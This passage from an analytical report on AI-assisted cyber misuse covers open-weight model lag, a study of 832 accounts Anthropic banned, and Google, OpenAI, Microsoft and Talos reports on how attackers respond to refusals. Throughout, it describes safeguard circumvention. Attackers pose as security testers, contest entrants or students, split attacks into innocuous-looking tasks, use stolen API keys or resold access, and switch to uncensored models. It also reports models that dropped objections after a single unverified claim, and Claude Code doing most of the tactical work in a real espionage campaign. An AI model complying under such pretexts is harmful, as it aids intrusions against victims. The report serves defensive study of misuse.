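Murphy and colleagues suggested another approach, building models that stop working when someone tries to retrain them. In early 2025 they regarded this as a direction for research, with no guarantee of success.

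### What download counts can show

Websites that share models usually publish download counts. A rising count for versions that don't refuse requests would show that they are becoming more popular or easier to find. A jump just after a company tightened the filters on a hosted model would be weak evidence that users were switching from it to these versions.

Download counts are a poor substitute for a misuse rate because they don't record what people ask the model or whether they ever run it. One hosting company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of people, while an automated system may download the same files every day and never ask the model anything harmful. Novelists, hobbyists and safety researchers also have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. People who already have a copy can keep using it even if downloads stop.

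### How far open-weight models lag behind

The value of safeguards on the best hosted models depends partly on how soon open-weight models can do the same things. Raschka (2026) measured this delay in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he counted the days since a public hosted model first scored at least as well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of 337 that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 64 days later. By 3 December, no open-weight model had scored higher, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

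The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry (2026) found in October, before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. The UK institute estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025.

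| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

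The last two rows are both for GLM-5.2, which lagged less behind the hosted models on short tasks than on a 32-step attack that the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute treats the longer lag as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. On the same attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The UK AI Security Institute has suggested two reasons why estimates differ. Developers trying to catch up may tune their models to well-known tests, or open-weight models may be worse at long tasks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, which fits the first explanation. If tuning to public tests explains that difference, the three-month figure understates how far open-weight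 models lag on unfamiliar work, which includes most real attacks.

None of these figures predicts when downloadable models will match everything hosted models can do. The 64-day lag applies only to the level of ability that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched, and anything a hosted model could do beyond that level stayed exclusive for longer. In its December tests, the UK institute judged that the lag in cybersecurity had broadly held. That lag was about five months, from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the release of Kimi's weights in November.

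An attacker who wants to run a model at home has to wait longer. Even at half a byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. According to an August 2025 summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year. The three-month lag therefore applies to people who can rent or buy a lot of hardware, or who use a company that hosts the model.

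### Whether safeguards only buy time

The UK institute expects its "adaptation buffer" to be temporary because building a model with a given ability gets cheaper every year, which means somebody will eventually publish one without effective safeguards. Until then, defenders can use the new ability to find and repair weaknesses.

The delay helps only if the repairs reach people in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them. Defenders also seem to be working harder. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that month, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that more people and money were going into repairs. He read reports of overstretched response teams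 as a sign of "the system working".

Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* on 26 June, while the government was still restricting Fable 5, that it was too late to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious people. The claim was premature then. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest hosted American models. By December, an open-weight model had caught up with Mythos 5 on the UK institute's three ranges, but Anthropic had released stronger models in the meantime. Uren's point holds for any fixed level of ability once enough months have passed, but not for the newest models, whose safeguards still protect abilities that attackers can't get from a downloadable model.

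The buffer also assumes that those safeguards hold. Someone who can find or obtain a working universal jailbreak for the leading model faces almost no delay instead of five months. The UK institute's experts have found such jailbreaks within hours.

How much misuse safeguards prevent after the buffer ends depends on whether blocked attackers switch to an open-weight model. Suppose 100 people a month want help with a kind of attack that only the best hosted model can support, and its safeguards stop 90 of them. An equally good open-weight model appears after five months. Without safeguards, 1,200 people would get help in the first year. If everyone blocked after the open-weight model appears switches to it, 750 get help, and the safeguards prevent misuse only in the first five months. If nobody switches, 120 get help. In that case, the safeguards keep preventing misuse long after the buffer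 ends, and a jailbreak of the hosted model stays valuable for just as long.

Price gives attackers a reason to switch to downloadable models. At advertised rates, a long simulated attack in the UK institute's July tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, it cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, each successful attack in the December tests cost about $42, according to Martin.

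Those prices are for models run by a hosting company, which can monitor and ban its customers whoever made the model. To escape all monitoring, an attacker has to run the model privately, which takes hardware and some skill. Companies have seen some attackers switch models, as a later section describes. An organised group with its own servers and a strong reason to avoid being watched has the most to gain from downloading a model, while a novice with a laptop may keep trying to get past a familiar chatbot's safeguards.

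## Accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse

An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves records with the company that runs it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses such records to study 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It banned more than 832 that year, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify what the user had done. They summarised each account's activity and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It groups hundreds of techniques under 14 tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or stealing data.

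The researchers recorded 13,873 actions, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, but this total is not a count of attacks. Accounts averaged about 17 actions each, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique about once per account, however often the attacker used it.

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to help write malware, and 65% used it to disguise code from security software. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading between computers on a network the attacker has already entered. Techniques for evading the defences on victims' computers appeared in 84% of accounts. This figure does not measure how many people got past Claude's own safeguards.

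Guru and colleagues don't report how many users circumvented a safeguard, or how often Claude refused. Some users may have had few safeguards to circumvent. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it mentioned that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no cybersecurity safeguards that block requests. A criminal using such a model faced only its trained refusals and the risk of a ban.

### How the risk score works

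The researchers gave every account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

risk score = threat (0 to 35) + vulnerability (0 to 35) + impact (0 to 30)

- **Threat** covers how clearly the user intended harm, how skilled they were, what investigators knew about them and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude itself graded their skill from their prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability** covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the user reached it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the programming interface for developers score highest because they make it easier to automate an attack.
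- **Impact** combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any of them will fail. Guru and colleagues add the three scores instead, so that worrying cases still show up when one part is missing or unclear. For example, if someone uses Claude to write working malware but investigators know of no victim, the account might get 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. Its total would be 60, whereas multiplying would give zero.

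Adding the parts of the score together makes sense for a team deciding which accounts to examine first, but it also means that scores can rise without any increase in successful attacks. The researchers say that the scores do not predict success. Scores may also rise because the models improve, since part of the score depends on what the model could contribute. The same person making the same requests would probably score higher with a more capable model.

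### The rise in riskier accounts

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain an increase of nearly 23 percentage points. If each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points.

Users also shifted from preparing attacks towards working inside victims' networks, but this change was much smaller. Account discovery (finding valid accounts inside a compromised network) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while attack tool development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues call the shift subtle. The most common techniques hardly changed, and the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves.

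A small change in behaviour can move many accounts into a higher category if their scores are close to the cut-off. For example, if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding about six points to every account's score would raise the share above the cut-off from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it during the year averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But those accounts were too few to explain the whole rise. If the two halves of the year had equal numbers of accounts, the second had about 94 more of the riskier accounts than the first.

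Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets its results as a sign that AI now does work inside networks for people who lack the skill to do it themselves. The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference that fits this view. However, Claude judged users' skill from what they typed, and a skilled attacker who gives short, simple instructions might look like a beginner.

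### How much selection could explain

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In mid-September 2025, near the study's midpoint, Anthropic discovered a largely automated espionage campaign. It responded by improving its cybersecurity classifiers and starting work on early detection of autonomous attacks, so in the second half of the study it was looking harder for the kind of user who gets the highest impact scores. Classifier results also feed into the impact score, so a more sensitive classifier might both catch more of these accounts and raise their scores.

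Keeping only well-documented accounts could add to the effect, because someone who spends days inside a victim's network leaves more material to classify than someone who asks for a single script. This selection favours riskier accounts in both halves, but it would exaggerate the rise if long, automated sessions became more common.

The change in odds shows how strong the bias would have to be to explain everything:

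(56.1 ÷ 43.9) ÷ (33.5 ÷ 66.5) ≈ 2.5

If Anthropic became about 2.5 times as likely to catch and select a riskier account, relative to other accounts, that alone would produce the whole rise, with no change in the people misusing Claude. The table shows this with an invented population of 1,000 offending accounts in each half. In the last column, the same result comes from investigators documenting fewer of the simple cases.

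| | First half | Second half, if riskier accounts are easier to catch | Second half, if fewer simple cases are documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier accounts misusing Claude | 335 | 335 | 335 |
| Other accounts misusing Claude | 665 | 665 | 665 |
| Chance that a riskier account enters the sample | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that another account enters the sample | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Riskier accounts in the sample | 67 | 168 | 67 |
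| Other accounts in the sample | 133 | 133 | 53 |
| Riskier share of the sample | 33.5% | 56% | 56% |

A factor of 2.5 is a big change for six months, so selection probably explains only part of the rise. If the relative chance had risen by only half, the true share of riskier accounts would have grown from 33.5% to about 46%. The true rise could also be larger than the measured one, because attackers who hide well never enter the sample and their numbers may have grown.

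Even an unbiased share would not be a misuse rate. Guru and colleagues write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but they support this with percentages, and the riskier share can grow while the total shrinks, as in the table's last column. They also don't give the number of Claude users, so readers can't calculate misuse per user. The study counts accounts rather than people, so someone who returns under a new name after a ban may appear twice.

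The study is strong evidence that criminals use Claude at every stage of an attack. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly this use is increasing, and it provides almost no evidence on whether circumvention is causing the increase.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The campaign Anthropic discovered in mid-September is a clearer case of circumvention. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

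Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers got around the refusals by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defences. They also divided the attack into tasks that looked routine individually. Claude Code then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

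The pretext held up for each request, but Anthropic eventually detected the group from the sustained pattern of its requests. At its peak, the group ran several operations per second, far faster than a person could work. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. It doesn't say when the campaign began, so it is unclear how long the attackers worked before they were detected.

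Monitoring therefore caught the attack that refusals had failed to stop, but too late for some of the victims. A filter that judges one request at a time would have struggled to catch it because the harm came from the combination of requests.

Few public cases connect a known bypass to known victims as directly as this one. But a well-funded state group can hire people to do the same work, so Claude probably made the campaign faster and larger rather than making it possible. Claude also hindered the operators at times by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so they had to check its results.

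Most of the group's other tools were ordinary open-source hacking software. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* pointed out that Anthropic named none of them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how much Claude added. In the later study of banned accounts, GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from those accounts in having built software around Claude to link the steps of an attack together.

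### Espionage, extortion and stolen keys in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse it detects. The cases can therefore show what attackers manage to do with Claude, but not how often.

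One group spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones. Anthropic's evidence fits public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers used Claude to set up phishing operations, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected their malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it.

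Anthropic explains at length how this group evaded its victims' defences, but not how it got Claude to help. The attackers may have used a pretext, as GTG-1002 did, or the model may have complied without one. Either way, refusals did not stop them, and Anthropic's monitoring stopped them only after they had done serious damage. In one intrusion, they had already taken more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

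The second case concerns suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another intrusion went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

During several intrusions, these criminals also stole API keys, the credentials that a company's software uses to access an AI model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a thief uses a customer's key, the customer pays for the computing power, and the activity appears to come from the customer. The thief thus evades the access rules and has less reason to fear a ban, because Anthropic can't simply treat the account's owner as a criminal. All the keys came from customers'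 systems, and Anthropic says the attackers did not compromise its own.

A stolen key does not turn off the model's refusals or classifiers. The ShinyHunters affiliates still had to get Claude to do the work, and Anthropic doesn't describe how they did it. The case therefore shows that the affiliates evaded one safeguard, but it doesn't show whether another failed.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude only through stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist rotated between keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

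In other cases, there may have been no safeguard to evade. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that used Claude to look for unknown flaws in security products, as security companies ordinarily do. By June 2026, Anthropic was blocking some prohibited hacking activity on its most capable models and sending riskier requests with legitimate uses through a vetting programme. But the September cases go back to December 2025, and Anthropic names only the families of models involved (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), not the versions, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of these attackers faced a filter that blocked requests. Cases where they didn't are evidence of misuse but not of circumvention.

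Anthropic argues that small operators can now run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The best example is the activist, who worked alone to build a search engine for exposing political opponents and loaded it with tens of millions of rows of personal data. But Anthropic has no comparison group of similar people working without AI. It also acknowledges that all the attacks used familiar methods, and that a human directed every step in several of the most serious ones.

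Martin quotes David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warning that companies will stop sharing findings about cases like these unless someone encourages or requires them to.

### Why Fable and Mythos have a clean record

In its September report, Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and it mentions the models' safeguards in the same sentence. It records one exception outside cybersecurity, a case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

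Attackers had little time to start using Fable 5. The public could use it for about 65 of the roughly 270 days that the report covers: three in June, before the suspension, and 62 in July and August.

The clean record is less surprising if Anthropic's statement covers only the published cases, as it may. The cybersecurity part of Anthropic's report describes six groups, or about 1.4 per 65 days. If a quarter of such groups would have chosen Fable 5 had it lacked its special safeguards, about 0.35 cases would be expected in 65 days. The chance of seeing none would then be around 70%, so the clean record would be very weak evidence about the safeguards' effect.

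The statement would be much more informative if it covered every account that Anthropic investigated. The June study alone includes 832 accounts banned in a year, or about 150 per 65 days. If only one in ten of those users would have chosen Fable 5, there should have been about 15 cases, and finding none would need an explanation. However, "no malicious activity" can hardly include failed attempts, because some people must have sent Fable 5 prohibited requests that its classifiers blocked.

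Strong safeguards are one possible explanation. In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, although the testers did not try to evade the classifiers. When the UK institute's testers tried to evade them, they needed days to get the model through even a few malicious steps.

Restricted access is a better explanation for Mythos 5's clean record, which mostly reflects the organisations Anthropic let use it. At least one criminal group, a Russian-speaking one that Anthropic calls GTG-50020, tried to get past this kind of restriction. It attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, but none worked.

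Attackers also had cheaper alternatives. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later, is cheaper to run and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Price matters less to someone using a stolen key, who may not need the strongest model anyway. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 points and Mythos scored 80. When the testers connected Sonnet to software that gave it hacking tools and kept it on task, it rivalled Mythos.

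Anthropic may also have recorded some misuse under Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Anthropic doesn't explain which model it would name in such a case.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse of Fable 5, because a successful jailbreak doesn't set off the classifiers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists partners and public sources among the ways it finds cases, but victims and investigators may need months to trace an attack, so an intrusion in August could easily have still been unknown on 10 September. Anthropic does keep 30 days of Fable 5 data, which gives its investigators more to search. The September report describes no case that matches the US government's reported suspicion in June that a group linked to China had used the Amazon jailbreak.

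These explanations can combine. A safeguard that delays an attacker by two days may be enough to deter them if Opus can do the job without delay, even though a determined expert could get past it. The clean record is therefore better evidence that criminals found Fable 5 unattractive during its first two months than that they could not break its safeguards.

Anthropic has not treated its existing safeguards as sufficient for stronger models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

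## How attackers change their route: reports from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

When a company bans an account, it usually can't see what the user does next, though other companies sometimes can. OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since February 2024 and Google since January 2025, and some of the same groups and habits appear repeatedly. Read in order, the reports are a rough record of how attackers respond to a refusal or a ban. The companies choose which cases to publish, so the record is better evidence of which responses occur than of how common they are.

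### Google's reports, January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, Google reported that groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran were using its Gemini model to fix code, research vulnerabilities and develop tools. The groups mostly failed to get past Gemini's safeguards, according to Google Cloud's *AI risk and resilience*. Few seem to have tried hard to do so. Computer Weekly reported that Google had seen a "handful" of low-effort attempts, which used publicly available jailbreak prompts.

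By November, some groups were more persistent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked group that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. When Gemini refused, the group claimed to be competing in a hacking contest, where such requests are normal, and got useful information. It used the same excuse in many later requests. An Iranian group, Temp.Zagros, also got refusals while developing malware, and posed as a student finishing a university project.

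The success of two groups is not enough to show that Gemini's refusals had weakened since January. Google also closed the accounts and used the cases to train Gemini and its classifiers to refuse such requests, so the excuses may have stopped working.

The Iranian group also exposed its own operation when it used Gemini. It pasted in a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. A false pretext may persuade the model, but the company can still read the conversation. Attackers who understand this have a reason to switch to an unmonitored model, even if the monitored one would comply.

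The same report describes malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. While running, the malware prompts Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to generate commands that collect documents. It reaches Qwen through the hosting company Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Requests like these look routine, so APT28 may not have needed to get around any refusals.

Criminals can also buy AI tools on underground forums, but these are not always the independent models that sellers advertise. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports Google's February 2026 finding that Xanthorox, sold as a purpose-built hacking AI, ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. A criminal who appears to have left the mainstream models may therefore still be using one through a reseller, and that model's developer may still be able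 to cut off access.

Google's reports from autumn 2026 are mainly about automation. According to CyberInsider, the September *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers a financially motivated attacker who used cooperating AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft campaign in under six hours. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion in which an attacker got into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and requested more graphics hardware to run AI workloads. This kind of theft could spare attackers the cost of hardware, one of the main obstacles to running a large open-weight model privately.

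In September, Google described the most advanced attackers as just beginning to move from prompting to agents. By 30 October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was advising companies on defending against intruders who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, which are ready-made packages of AI agents for testing a network's defences. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". This change in wording over ten weeks suggests that use of these frameworks was spreading quickly, but it doesn't measure how many intrusions involved them.

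Differences between countries are also hard to interpret. In The Record's article *Nation-state hackers using Gemini for malicious campaigns*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that North Korea and Iran adopted AI early to deceive victims more effectively, while Chinese groups were developing various uses for agents.

Google's statements about refusals are general remarks and single examples, so they can't show whether attackers got around refusals less often in 2026 than in 2025. The shift to agents also makes the comparison harder. If agent frameworks split attacks into harmless-looking tasks, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did, refusals could become rarer while misuse rises.

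### OpenAI's reports, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's reports give more space to fraud and covert propaganda. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, or about two a month. In the hacking cases, OpenAI found that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests", and users generally asked for something more innocent instead. One Russian-speaking developer, after failing to get malware directly, requested pieces of code that each had legitimate uses and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI could not check what happened outside its platform, but it found no evidence that the developer gained abilities unavailable from public sources.

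Some banned groups came back. OpenAI disrupted a Russian propaganda operation called Stop News in 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025. This time the operators generated fewer images and more video scripts, including prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Scam centres also tend to start again after a ban, changing some of their habits. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported.

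At least one group banned by one company was later found using another company's models. OpenAI disrupted a propaganda operation it called A2Z in 2024, and Anthropic exposed an operation by the same actor in 2025. OpenAI made the connection because Anthropic had published a detailed report. The group may have turned to Claude because of the ban, or it may already have been using both companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes two operations that appeared to come from China and had used, or tried to use, models from both OpenAI and another American developer.

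OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who tried to use ChatGPT for a political smear campaign. In mid-October 2025, the user asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped asking. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

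The refusal therefore did not prevent the campaign. The wider programme had hundreds of staff and ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own computers, so it had other ways to write a plan. OpenAI did not establish which one it used. But the campaign achieved little. None of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108. It is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT's help would have made the campaign more effective.

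OpenAI only learned that the campaign had gone ahead when the user returned with the progress report. If the user had edited the report with another model, OpenAI would have seen only the refusal, and could easily have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

The actors and tasks in OpenAI's later 2026 reports are similar to those of 2025. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. The users disguised their locations with VPNs, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

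In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and recruited people in Latin America to do research for a front organisation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that these recruits wrote much of what the organisation published, apparently without knowing who employed them. Closing the ChatGPT accounts could not stop the recruits' work.

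### Logs from attackers' own computers

Coding assistants leave records of conversations on the computers that run them, and Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected many such records from malicious users. Model developers usually lack this evidence. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that safeguards provided little protection on any of the platforms Talos saw. Most of the users got models to comply without sophisticated techniques, often just by claiming to have permission.

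One user asked a model for a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model built a basic version, then began to object as it became clear that the target was real. It kept resisting even though the user repeatedly claimed to own the machines involved, but the user already had the tool and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. In another case, a model objected that a bulk-email scheme was close to phishing, then dropped the objection after the operator made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from. When a model refused a third user's task, the user gave it to an uncensored model, which completed it.

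Talos and OpenAI measured different things, which is why these findings seem to contradict OpenAI's statement that its models consistently refused. OpenAI was describing openly malicious requests, whereas Talos looked at whether users eventually got help. The Russian-speaking malware developer would count as a success for the safeguards on OpenAI's measure and as a failure on Talos's. Whether users eventually got help matters more for estimating misuse.

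Talos's sample probably overstates how often attackers succeed, because someone who gives up after one refusal leaves a short log that may never attract attention, while someone who builds a working tool leaves a long one. The most careful attackers may leave no logs, so the sample may miss them too.

### Microsoft and the trade in stolen access

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a business that circumvented AI safeguards. Microsoft calls the network behind it Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, its members collected customers' login credentials that were exposed online and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. They altered what the services would do and sold access to other people, with instructions for making prohibited content. Buyers mainly wanted sexual images, often of celebrities.

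The thieves in Anthropic's reports who used stolen keys still had to get around Claude's refusals. Storm-2139 sold its customers a way around both the access rules and the content filters, so they didn't need their own stolen password or jailbreak. In a network like this, a few skilled people can make misuse possible for many unskilled ones.

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities. It also reported that some members had turned on one another after the seizure. This suggests the lawsuit disrupted the sellers, but it doesn't show whether their customers stopped making such images or found another supplier.

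### Which responses actually followed a refusal

An attacker can respond to a refusal in at least seven ways. The table gives one case of each and what is known to have happened before it.

| Response | Documented case | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up | The user planning the campaign against Takaichi stopped asking, but the campaign went ahead (OpenAI) | A refusal |
| Rewording the request | A Russian-speaking developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code (OpenAI) | A refusal |
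| Offering a false pretext | A China-linked group claimed to be in a hacking contest (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | A refusal |
| Buying or stealing access | Customers bought access from Storm-2139 (Microsoft) | Not known |
| Moving to another hosted model | The actor behind A2Z turned up on Claude (OpenAI) | A ban, though the group may already have used both |
| Running an open-weight model | A user switched to an uncensored model (Talos) | A refusal |
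| Using a ready-made attack framework | Intruders used ARTEX and similar tools (Google Threat Intelligence Group) | Not known |

The example of attackers giving up is doubtful because their campaign continued. Giving up is the hardest response to confirm, since a developer sees only that the requests have stopped. Talos doesn't identify the uncensored model in its case, but it was probably open-weight, because most uncensored models are altered versions of open-weight models.

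Only the switch to an uncensored model clearly shows displacement, because the same person took the same task elsewhere after a refusal and completed it. The campaign against Takaichi comes close, but nobody outside it knows what replaced ChatGPT. People who steal access or use attack frameworks may never have been refused. Stolen access is free and a framework saves time, so both would be attractive even if models had no safeguards.

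Attackers who reword a request or give a false pretext are still using the same model, so these tactics are not displacement. They also take very little effort, which may be why they are so common in Talos's logs. If a new excuse works within minutes, an attacker has no need to find another model. Better safeguards could therefore cause more displacement than weak ones, and a rise in switching might mean that refusals had become harder to get around.

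### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

Google, OpenAI and Microsoft do not appear to publish a count of blocked attackers who later succeeded elsewhere. Matching cases between companies, as OpenAI did with A2Z, would not be enough to produce one, because the share of moves that companies find and report is unknown. Suppose a company bans 100 groups and three of them later appear in other companies' reports. About six have moved if those companies find and report half of the groups that move to them, but all 100 have moved if they find and report only 3%. Groups that now run a model on their own computers would not appear in the reports.

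Comparisons between years are not much more reliable, because the reports have changed. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, contains ten cases, while the company's reports from June to October 2026 usually cover a single theme and one or two operations. The October 2025 report has three cases labelled as cyber operations and the February 2026 report has none, but this doesn't show that hackers had stopped using ChatGPT.

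The reports also vary in what they count. OpenAI's total of 40 networks counts each network as one case, but a network can be a few people with a handful of accounts or a large criminal business. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi had one banned account, while the programme behind the campaign had hundreds of staff. Google's January 2025 report centred on Gemini, and its autumn 2026 reports also cover other companies' tools. The May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws partly on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so the number of cases Google can find depends on which victims hire Mandiant. More investigators would also find more cases, even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

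In September 2026, Hultquist told ITPro that every attacker probably now uses AI in some way (*We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If so, the number of attackers who use AI is no longer a useful measure, and investigators would need to measure uplift instead.

The companies also have commercial reasons to present their findings in ways that suit them. OpenAI benefits from showing that its models refuse harmful requests and add little to an attacker's abilities. Its October 2025 report estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, but does not give the underlying numbers. Its June 2026 report concerns propaganda that blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, an argument in which OpenAI has an obvious stake.

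Google and Cisco also sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the danger. Google Threat Intelligence Group announced the November findings in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a post that also promoted Google's AI defence product. Admissions against a company's interest are more convincing. For example, Google admitted that Gemini helped a group it had just refused, and OpenAI admitted that a campaign went ahead without ChatGPT.

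## Sexual image abuse before and after restrictions changed

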